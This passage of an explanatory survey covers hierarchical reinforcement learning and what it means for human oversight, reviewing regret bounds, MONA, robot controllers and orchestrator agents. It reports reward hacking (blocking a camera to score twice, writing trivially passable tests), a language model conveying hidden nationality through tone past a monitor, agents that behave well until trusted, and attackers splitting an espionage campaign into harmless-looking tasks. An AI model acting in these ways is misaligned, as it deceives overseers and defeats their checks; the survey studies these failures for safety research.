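worker's reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀ + κ (if the final state is the goal)

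The bonus for reaching the goal, κ, is set to at least twice the number of steps in the whole task, which makes it 2,000 here. The ratings for one stretch add up to at most 100. If a worker's chance of reaching the goal falls by one percentage point, its expected bonus falls by 20 points, so it will accept much lower ratings to reach the goal. The bonus has to be this large because missing a goal can ruin everything that comes afterwards.

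This is a partial form of reward hiding, because the worker receives the task reward from its own 100 steps but not from the other 900.

The bonus also reduces non-stationarity. Once workers nearly always reach their goals, the manager's problem stops changing, so Yan and Lipton's algorithm plans as if the worker will reach every goal. Hierarchical Actor-Critic makes a similar assumption when it trains managers with hindsight.

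The main theorem bounds *regret*, the reward a system loses while it learns, compared with the best policy that reaches its goals. Total regret is at most about the sum of the regrets in the separate sub-tasks, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of attempts. Errors therefore add up rather than multiply. If each worker falls 2 points short, the total loss over ten goals is about 20 points out of 1,000. If each shortfall were double the one before, the seventh alone would exceed the 100 points that a stretch is worth. With a standard learning algorithm for the sub-tasks, a hundred times as many runs cuts the average loss per run to about a tenth.

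When people give numerical ratings, they never have to judge the plan, because the manager can add up the ratings for each stretch. The hierarchy also makes each judgement shorter, but people still have to review all 1,000 steps because the algorithm needs ratings on every stretch of every training run.

### When people can only compare

Many systems learn from comparisons, in which a person says which of two outputs is better. Suppose the worker has two ways to reach goal A, worth 90 and 80 points, and two ways to reach goal B, worth 20 and 10. A person who compares the two ways for each goal will pick the first both times, and would do the same if the values for A and B were swapped. The worker can learn the better way to reach each goal from these comparisons, but the manager can't learn which goal to set.

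Yan and Lipton prove that for any deterministic way of training the manager on such comparisons alone, there is some task where the loss never shrinks, however many comparisons people make. People may therefore also need to compare whole plans.

To compare two plans, a person has to assume something about how well the workers will carry them out. The person can judge each plan by what the workers can do now, which gives unbiased feedback but requires keeping track of the workers as they improve. Or the person can assume that the workers will carry out every goal perfectly, which is easier but favours plans that are beyond the current workers, such as an excellent outline for a text they can't write.

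Both kinds of feedback work in theory. The error from having too few comparisons of workers' stretches shrinks as 1/√N with the first kind and as 1/N^¼ with the second, where N is the number of comparisons. Halving it takes 4 times as many comparisons with the first kind and 16 times as many with the second.

These rates need more assumptions than the result for numerical ratings. A single set of weights on known features must determine how good any behaviour is. Designers also can't add the bonus to a comparison, so they must be able to instruct people to give enough weight to reaching the goal. If comparisons of short stretches of behaviour already cover all the relevant features, Yan and Lipton advise against asking people about plans.

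### Whether the goals are reachable and worth reaching

The proofs assume that each goal has some policy that is certain to reach it in the time allowed. HIRO's manager often set goals that broke this assumption. Small failure rates matter over a long task. If a task has ten goals and workers reach each one 99% of the time, they reach all ten in about 90% of runs, but if they reach each one 95% of the time, that falls to about 60%.

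Some systems use human feedback to choose goals and a separate mechanism to keep those goals achievable. In *MENTOR* (2024), people guide the manager's choice of goals, and a distance limit controls how hard the goals are. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2024) trains the manager on human preferences and uses the worker's value function to discourage goals the worker can't achieve.

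A reachable goal may still be a bad one. Yan and Lipton measure regret against the best policy that uses the available goals, so they acknowledge that the learned policy is "only as good as the goal function". A system that could aim only for the worse of Dietterich's two doors could learn to reach it perfectly and have no regret. As a partial remedy, they suggest supplying several sets of goals and letting the system learn which works best, though at least one set must be good. They point out that people often already have useful goals, such as the outline they follow when writing an essay.

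Some faults also appear only when someone reads several stretches together. The eighth argument in an essay may contradict the second, although each reads well by itself. In the theory, a rating can account for this because it depends on the state, which includes everything written so far. But a person who can reliably read only 100 words at a time could not check the eighth argument against the second. The theory limits the length of output a person has to judge, but not how much background they need to judge it.

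Yan and Lipton did not run experiments, but Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on website planning in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their system breaks a vague request into a tree of small decisions and asks a non-expert multiple-choice or ranking questions about each one. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care. The system then writes a requirements document, and a language model checks what share of the user's actual requirements the document meets.

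On 37 cases, documents written with Gemini 2.5 Pro met 55% of the requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues report this as a 54% relative improvement. Google's coding tool met 46% without asking any questions, so the relative improvement over that tool was 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system led Claude Code by only two percentage points. Another language model simulated most of the users. The results suggest that small questions can help people specify a plan, but the users did not have to judge a worker's steps.

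### Removing the reason to plan ahead

Hiding information can help an overseer by making a sub-task self-contained. Someone can check whether a robot has reached a door without studying the rest of its route. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add that tasks needing little context are easier to give to a less trusted worker, since not as much sensitive information has to be shared.

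Hiding may also affect what a worker learns to do. A worker that receives no reward after its goal has no incentive to prepare for anything later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to prevent some kinds of *reward hacking*, in which an agent receives high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself, so an overseer who looks at one step at a time can easily miss them.

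One test is a small grid where an agent should push a single box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning finds that it can block the camera and then score twice.

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action on only two things:

reward = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the current state, its immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives the agent an incentive to influence later states and rewards.

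Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the code for the grid and used the original published data to confirm the contrast between the two agents. The ordinary agent hacked its reward 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues also had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program, rewarding it for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA received the same feedback and scored lower on that reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

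### Where the analogy with reward hiding fails

A feudal worker under strict reward hiding looks like a MONA agent, since neither learns from the outcome of the whole task. But the worker usually has a much longer horizon. In the language-model experiments, MONA trained one step at a time, while a worker with a 100-step goal learns to plan across all 100. On the grid, Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking became more likely as they lengthened the horizon. A worker's incentives may even extend past its current goal to the next one, as they do in Manenti and Iannelli's system.

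The manager is a bigger problem, because it still learns from the reward for the whole task by ordinary reinforcement learning. On the grid, a manager could discover the camera trick and divide it into goals: put a box in front of the camera, put a box in the hole, put another box in the hole. Each worker would earn its reward by doing as instructed, so someone who checked the workers one at a time would find nothing wrong. Reward hiding would move the hack up to the manager without removing the incentive for it. The overseer would still have one advantage over someone watching a flat agent, because the trick would appear in the sequence of goals, if a person can read them.

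Another experiment shows that MONA's protection can depend on the source of the long-term judgement. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one using only the rewritten version. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, in one example describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when approval came from a judgement of the rewritten text. When approval was based on the decision a frozen model then made, the model again learned to convey nationality.

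A feudal manager's reward has the same weakness, since it depends on what happened after the manager set a goal. MONA's protection would apply at this level only if a person judged each goal in advance by whether it seems useful. Yan and Lipton's comparisons of plans, made on the assumption that the workers are perfect, come fairly close to this.

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that just contains the expected test answers. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert Go players at first took for a blunder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise accepts some loss of performance, and warns that a very capable agent could still exploit the approval itself.

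Imperfect overseers are another difficulty. Heath replaced the grid's perfect approval signal with one that a model had learned from examples. The best of these agents never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have learned too little to do anything well, including hacking its reward.

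### What the worker and the manager can't notice

On the grid, a worker that receives only the goal "put the box on this square" has no information that the square is in front of the camera, so it can't object to the purpose of putting the box there.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar danger in chains of AI agents that delegate to one another. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a harmful request can pass all the way down because no single part of it looks wrong. They also discuss the *authority gradient*, a term from aviation for a gap in rank or experience so large that junior crew don't speak up. An AI worker trained to follow instructions might be equally reluctant to challenge them. They propose that agents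 question requests that are technically allowed but ambiguous in context, or refer them to a person.

This argument rests on an analogy with people, and it matters only for workers that could understand a purpose if they were told it. A maze worker with a table of values could not object to anything, though a language model might.

A designer could hide the task reward from such workers but tell them the purpose. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem is about what training rewards an agent for, not what the agent knows. A worker could therefore know enough to object while earning reward only for its own short task. None of these studies tested that combination. The extra knowledge could also help a worker find single-step hacks.

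The manager doesn't know how the worker met its goal. This is a standard problem in economics, called the principal-agent problem, in which a *principal* gives a task to an *agent* that may have different aims and has information the principal lacks. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economic theory to AI systems that delegate.

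In their example, a mine owner can see how much gold a miner finds but not how hard the miner works. A miner who works hard has a two-thirds chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold, compared with one-third for a miner who shirks. Otherwise the find is worth $500. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard, but a $100 bonus for a $2,000 find does, and it raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

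A worker's goal reward is much like this bonus, because both depend only on results, not on how the work is done. The bonus solves laziness, the only problem in the example. If the miner could also find gold faster by weakening the tunnel, the bonus would encourage that too, and the owner would find out only by inspecting the mine.

Economists call the miner's case *moral hazard*, or hidden action. They use *adverse selection* for hidden information about what the agent is like, as when a used-car seller knows the car is faulty. Rauba and colleagues apply moral hazard to an AI agent that is already secretly working against its principal, and adverse selection to one that behaves well until it has gained trust and freedom. A manager that receives only reports of goals met could not tell either kind of agent from an honest worker.

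They recommend monitoring and rewards based on outcomes for hidden action, and better screening for hidden information. Full monitoring is seldom practical, because delegating a task is of little use if checking it takes longer than doing it. Rewards based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacks, as Farquhar and colleagues found.

The theory also assumes a conflict of aims. Rauba and colleagues point to evidence that language models sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them. A simple feudal worker pursues only its reward, so the conflict in its case comes from whatever the designers left out of that reward. Rauba and colleagues set out a research programme but do not test their remedies.

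### Reports and questions between levels

A manager that can't watch its workers could rely on reports from them. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, propose hierarchies of AI systems that report to one another and to people, and cite Dayan and Hinton's paper among the work to build on. They compare this to a company whose chief executive reads managers' summaries and can ask for more detail from further down. To build such a hierarchy, researchers might first let the system learn what information is useful to pass upwards, then use human feedback to make the reports readable.

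Critch and Krueger also suggest that uncertain workers send questions upwards, and that people answer them at most levels, not only at the top. This would give a worker a way to raise doubts about its goal. They warn that organisations might employ too few people to do this properly, either to work faster or to avoid accountability.

Their main worry about the reports is that nobody knows how to make sure they reflect reality and are not just "rationalizations". The loan experiment is a small example of how a report can mislead. The rewritten application was in effect a report from one stage to the next, and it passed on the applicant's nationality even though an automated monitor read all of it and found almost nothing to penalise. Farquhar and colleagues discovered this by changing only the nationality in the original applications, which made the ordinary model's decisions much worse. An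 overseer could test other reports the same way, by changing a fact that should make no difference and checking whether the next level acts differently.

Rewarding a worker for a convincing report could make matters worse. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer approves it can make single-step hacking more likely.

### Telling each level how to behave

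Designers can also put more of what they care about into the rewards. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) let people describe in ordinary words which sub-tasks an agent should choose and how it should carry them out. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the descriptions into code for two rewards, one for the manager and one for the worker. The manager's reward depends on the state, the sub-task the manager picks and the previous sub-task. The worker's reward depends on the state, the current sub-task and the worker's action. The system adds these rewards to the usual task reward and goal reward.

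They tried this in three simulated settings. In *Rescue World*, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one kind before starting on another, and keep out of dangerous areas while carrying them. In *iTHOR*, a household simulator, it had to alternate between apples and eggs, and avoid a stool when handling eggs. In *Kitchen*, it had to chop vegetables in a set order, using workers that were already trained.

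For comparison, the language model also wrote a single "flat" reward based only on the state and action, and the system trained both levels with this reward. The table gives the share of agents that followed each rule as well as possible, counting only those that completed the task.

| Setting | Rule | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Order of sub-tasks | 12.5% | 76.9% |
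| Rescue World | Avoiding danger | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| iTHOR | Order of sub-tasks | 0% | 87.5% |
| iTHOR | Avoiding the stool | 0% | 75.0% |
| Kitchen | Order of chopping | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. Qian and colleagues prove that a flat reward can't express some rules, and the ordering rules in the first two settings are among them because the state has no record of the previous sub-task. Designers could fix this by adding one. The *Kitchen* result is more persuasive because a flat reward could express the chopping rule there. Doing so required determining from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and only one of the flat rewards did this correctly.

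The stool rule shows how knowing the sub-task helps. The flat code penalised the agent for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an egg. With separate rewards, the code could apply the penalty throughout the sub-task.

Thirty people then watched videos from *Rescue World* or *Kitchen* and rated how well the agents followed the instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Rescue World*, agents with separate rewards averaged 4.64 overall, compared with 3.46 for those with flat rewards. Most of the difference came from the ratings for the order of deliveries, while the ratings for avoiding danger were similar. In *Kitchen*, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

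With this method, a manager doesn't need to watch its worker to discourage a known kind of harm, because the worker's reward penalizes it. A rule against scraping the wall could apply on every trip to the far door. But people still have to think of the rule, and the viewers in this study rated the agents only on instructions that someone had already written.

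## Managers and workers in robots and language-model agents

Almost all the robots in the experiments so far were simulated. Several companies now build real robots and software agents with a similar structure, in which a slow level decides what to do and a fast level does it. Few of these systems are strictly feudal, which requires the upper level to set explicit goals and the lower level to learn from a separate reward for reaching them.

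### A learned vector inside a humanoid robot

*Helix*, published in February 2025 by the robotics company Figure, describes a controller for a humanoid robot's upper body that consists of two neural networks. System 2 is a vision-language model, trained on images and text from the internet. It has 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second. System 1 has 80 million parameters and controls the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, so it acts about 25 times for every update from System 2.

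Figure's Helix has two levels because vision-language models cope well with unfamiliar objects and instructions but run too slowly to control a hand, while small motor networks are fast but don't generalise. In the ant experiments, a hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration. It can't help Helix that way, because Helix learned by imitating about 500 hours of movements that people had performed by remote control.

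At each update, System 2 takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command in words, and compresses them into a single vector. System 1 receives the same kind of images and positions, but more often, along with the latest vector. It does not receive the words, so if someone tells the robot to "pick up the desert item" and there is a toy cactus on the table, whatever System 1 needs from that request has to come through the vector.

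Figure trained both networks together to reduce the difference between the robot's movements and the recorded ones. Corrections pass from System 1 back through the vector into System 2. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked this route in FeUdal Networks so that goals would keep their meaning. Helix has no goal reward, and nothing in its training ties a vector to a result that someone could check. It therefore resembles a feudal system only in structure. An overseer can read the command a person gave, but not the vector System 2 produces from it.

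System 1 also produces its own estimate of how much of the task is complete, with no outside test of success. This makes it easier to run several behaviours in sequence, but if the estimate is wrong, the robot may move on too early.

Another vision-language model generated the training instructions in hindsight, producing for each recorded clip the instruction that would have led to the action in it. Like HIRO's relabelling, these instructions describe what happened, which may differ from what the human operator was trying to do.

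### A stricter boundary lower down

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a system that extends control to the whole body and adds a third level, System 0. The System 2 rate given below is from the first Helix.

| Level | Updates per second | Main inputs | What it passes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7–9 | Images and a command in words | A learned vector |
| System 1 | 200 | Head and palm cameras, touch sensors, body position, the vector | A target for every joint |
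| System 0 | 1,000 | Joint positions, movement of the body, the joint targets | Commands to the motors |

The boundary between System 1 and System 0 is much closer to a feudal one. System 1 sends a set of joint targets, which is a raw-state goal, and System 0 only has to match it. Figure trained System 0 separately, using reinforcement learning in simulation, to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. System 0 receives no images or words, so it has no information about whether the robot is crossing the kitchen to load the dishwasher or to leave the room. Unlike the workers in the 1992 scheme, it learned from human movements rather than from its manager's commands.

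An overseer could easily check these goals by comparing each target with the joint's actual position. But a target lasts only five milliseconds and shows almost nothing about what the robot is trying to achieve. The decisions a person would most want to read, such as which object to pick up and where to take it, pass through the vector one level higher.

Figure demonstrated Helix 02 with a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The robot took four minutes and 61 actions, with no human help. The video shows that a three-level controller can complete a long household task, but the announcement doesn't give a success rate.

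Figure measured success much more carefully for the next version, Helix 2.5. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, describes tests in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. Figure compared a model pretrained on Index, a large dataset of human activity, with an otherwise identical model that lacked this pretraining. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's results, reports that the pretrained model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) and the other in 35 (8%). Figure gave no credit for partly finished tasks and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

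This is good evidence for the pretraining but no evidence about the hierarchy, because Figure used the same architecture in both models. We also can't tell from these counts how many of the 183 failures each level caused. A robot that leaves a toy on the floor may have chosen the wrong next step, or chosen correctly and then failed to grasp the toy, and the two faults need different fixes.

Two experiments would help. The first is to train a single network on the same data and run it at whatever speed the hardware allows. The second is to replace the vector partway through a task and check whether the robot's movements change to match, as Vezhnevets and colleagues did with goals in *Seaquest*.

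### A command in words

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) introduces a robot model meant to work in homes it has never been in. The model first describes the next step, such as picking up a plate, in ordinary words, whereas Helix uses a vector. It then generates the movements for that step about one second at a time. A single network learned both jobs from examples, with no separate reward for carrying out the written step. So it too resembles a feudal system only in structure, although its goals are explicit.

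Commands written in words make some kinds of oversight simple. Software can store each command, and a person or another program could stop or replace a bad one before the robot moves. To check Helix's vector in this way, someone would first have to work out what its numbers do.

A short command leaves out a lot. "Pick up the plate" does not specify how hard to grip the plate or which way to carry it, while a vector can convey such details even if nobody has a word for them. A later model from Physical Intelligence partly makes up for this by accepting more kinds of instruction. Its training prompts included detailed language, generated images of the intended result and notes about the recorded episode, so they covered how to do a task as well as what to do. An overseer can inspect all of these.

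Wu and colleagues found that a robot can write a correct plan and then not follow it, so people who can read a command still need to test its effect. Comparing the success rates of Helix and π0.5 would not show how much readable commands reduce performance, because the robots, training data and tasks all differ. To measure that, someone would have to build two versions of the same robot that differ only in the message between the levels.

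### Orchestrators and sub-agents

Language-model agents can also divide work between levels. An *orchestrator* splits a job into parts and creates *sub-agents* to do them. A language model usually runs each one. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes one such system, called Agent Swarm.

The orchestrator gives a sub-agent a written prompt, which typically describes the task, any necessary background and the form the answer should take. The sub-agent searches, reads and uses tools within its own *context window*, the text a model can take into account at one time. When it finishes, it sends back an answer or a summary.

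In one of Kimi's examples, a user requests the top three creators in each of 100 niche areas of YouTube. The orchestrator first researches and defines the areas, then creates 100 sub-agents to search them in parallel. If one sub-agent covers restored clocks, it needs the question and the definition of its area. It has no information about the other 99 searches or why the user wants the list unless the orchestrator provides it. The sub-agent might return three names with a sentence about each, and the pages it read and the candidates it rejected would stay in its context window.

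Separate context windows hide information from both manager and worker, as the levels of Dayan and Hinton's maze did. They also keep the manager's job manageable. An orchestrator that received 100 full search histories might have no room left in its context window for its own work.

Kimi presents the separation as an advantage because it prevents groupthink. It stops sub-agents from copying one another's mistakes, but also from correcting them, since they can't read one another's work. If one sub-agent ranks creators by subscribers and another by views, each list may look fine by itself, and the orchestrator can detect the mismatch only if the sub-agents report their criteria.

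An overseer is in a better position here than in most feudal systems because the prompts, searches and answers are mostly text, and software can keep all of it. Information hidden from the orchestrator therefore doesn't have to be hidden from a person. But according to Kimi, a swarm can have up to 100 sub-agents and take up to 1,500 coordinated steps, and few people would read that much for every job.

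### Training the orchestrator alone

Moonshot trained Agent Swarm's orchestrator by reinforcement learning, while the sub-agents ran on frozen earlier versions of the model. The training treated the sub-agents' work as part of the environment, so the orchestrator learned which tasks to hand out and when, but the sub-agents learned nothing. Agent Swarm is not strictly feudal, because its sub-agents receive explicit goals but no reward for reaching them.

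Freezing the workers removes the non-stationarity that HIRO's relabelling was meant to correct. It also avoids having to decide which workers deserve credit. If 20 sub-agents contribute to a correct answer, some may still have done poor work, and a shared reward would reinforce that poor work too.

As in Ahuja and colleagues' game, a frozen worker also gives the level above a reason to keep its commands in ordinary language.

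*Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, a newsletter article, reports that the orchestrator was rewarded for creating sub-agents as well as for solving problems correctly. Such a bonus can get a model to try delegating when it would otherwise do everything itself. On its own, the bonus would also reward creating sub-agents that add nothing, so it has to be small compared with the reward for correct answers or be phased out during training.

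According to the technical report, Agent Swarm finishes jobs up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Much of that speedup is to be expected from doing several things at once. It shows that the orchestrator learned to find parts of a job that can run in parallel, but it is little evidence of whether hiding information between the levels improves the work.

### SCOPE, a feudal agent for a text game

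The much smaller system in *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) is closer to the 1992 scheme and was tested in better experiments. It consists of a manager and a worker trained to play TextCraft, a text-only game based on *Minecraft*. The player must collect materials and combine them in the right order to make a particular item, and earns a reward only for the finished item.

A language model is used only once, at the start, when it receives 50 example games and writes a program that divides any recorded game into subgoals, along with a test of whether each subgoal has been reached. Each subgoal is a list of items. For the task of making a wooden trapdoor, the subgoals were one log, then six planks, then one trapdoor.

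The worker first imitates the recorded games and then improves by reinforcement learning. Its input contains the items it holds, the current subgoal and the available recipes, but not the final item. Reinforcement learning uses only the attempts that reach the subgoal, and gives each action more weight if the attempt is short. The manager then trains with the finished worker and learns only from whether the final item gets made. This is a feudal system in the strict sense because the manager and worker have separate rewards, the subgoals are explicit, and the final goal is hidden from the worker.

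SCOPE made the right item in 56% of games. ADaPT, a hierarchical agent that relies on a large language model throughout the game, did so in 52% with GPT-3.5 and 58% with GPT-4o. SCOPE has only 11 million parameters and took 3 seconds per game, compared with 164 for ADaPT with GPT-3.5. But SCOPE also learned from nearly half a million example games of this one task, so the comparison is better evidence about model size and speed than about which design plans better.

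The comparisons between versions of SCOPE are more useful:

| Version | Games completed |
|---|---|
| Subgoals written by hand | 58% |
| Subgoals from the language model's program | 56% |
| No subgoals, one level | 28% |
| Fixed list of handwritten subgoals, no manager to adjust it | 24% |
| A quarter of the item names in the subgoals swapped | 9% |
| All item names swapped | 2% |

The one-level version had the same kind of network and training as the worker but pursued the final item directly, and it completed half as many games. A worker that followed a fixed list of subgoals did slightly worse than the one-level agent, because nothing adjusted the plan when it missed a step. The trained manager learned to set subgoals that its particular worker could reach.

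Lu and colleagues consider the language model's subgoals much harder to interpret than the handwritten ones, which list everything the player should hold after each crafting step. In the trapdoor example, a reader could follow either. If the handwritten subgoals are easier to read, that advantage came with almost no loss in performance. The difference was two percentage points, which could easily be chance even over the 1,000 games set aside for testing.

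Swapping item names did far more damage. Lu and colleagues changed the names but not the test of success. A worker might then receive a subgoal that names the wrong item, paired with a recorded game in which that item is never produced. With a quarter of the names swapped, the worker reached only 29% of its subgoals, and the agent did much worse than one with no subgoals.

Training also kept the manager from learning how a failed attempt changes the player's items. When the worker missed a subgoal in the simulated game, the simulation returned the manager to the situation before the attempt, so the manager learned that some subgoals fail but didn't see the effects. In the real game, a failed attempt can leave the player with a pile of unneeded materials. Lu and colleagues found that the worker made most of its mistakes when it started from unusual collections of items like these.

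### When the purpose is hidden on purpose

SCOPE's worker could use the name of the final item only to play better, but a general language model might refuse a task if told what the task was for. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be state-sponsored had used its Claude model to carry out parts of an espionage campaign without telling the model the group's real purpose.

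This is a real case of the danger Tomašev and colleagues described. Here the people giving the orders hid the purpose deliberately, whereas a feudal system hides it by default, and a manager trained only on results isn't rewarded for revealing it.

A single case can't establish how much hiding the purpose mattered, because nobody ran the same campaign with the purpose stated to see how many of the tasks the model would have refused. It also doesn't show how common such misuse is, because a company can report only the cases it detects, and requests that look harmless one at a time are among the hardest to detect.
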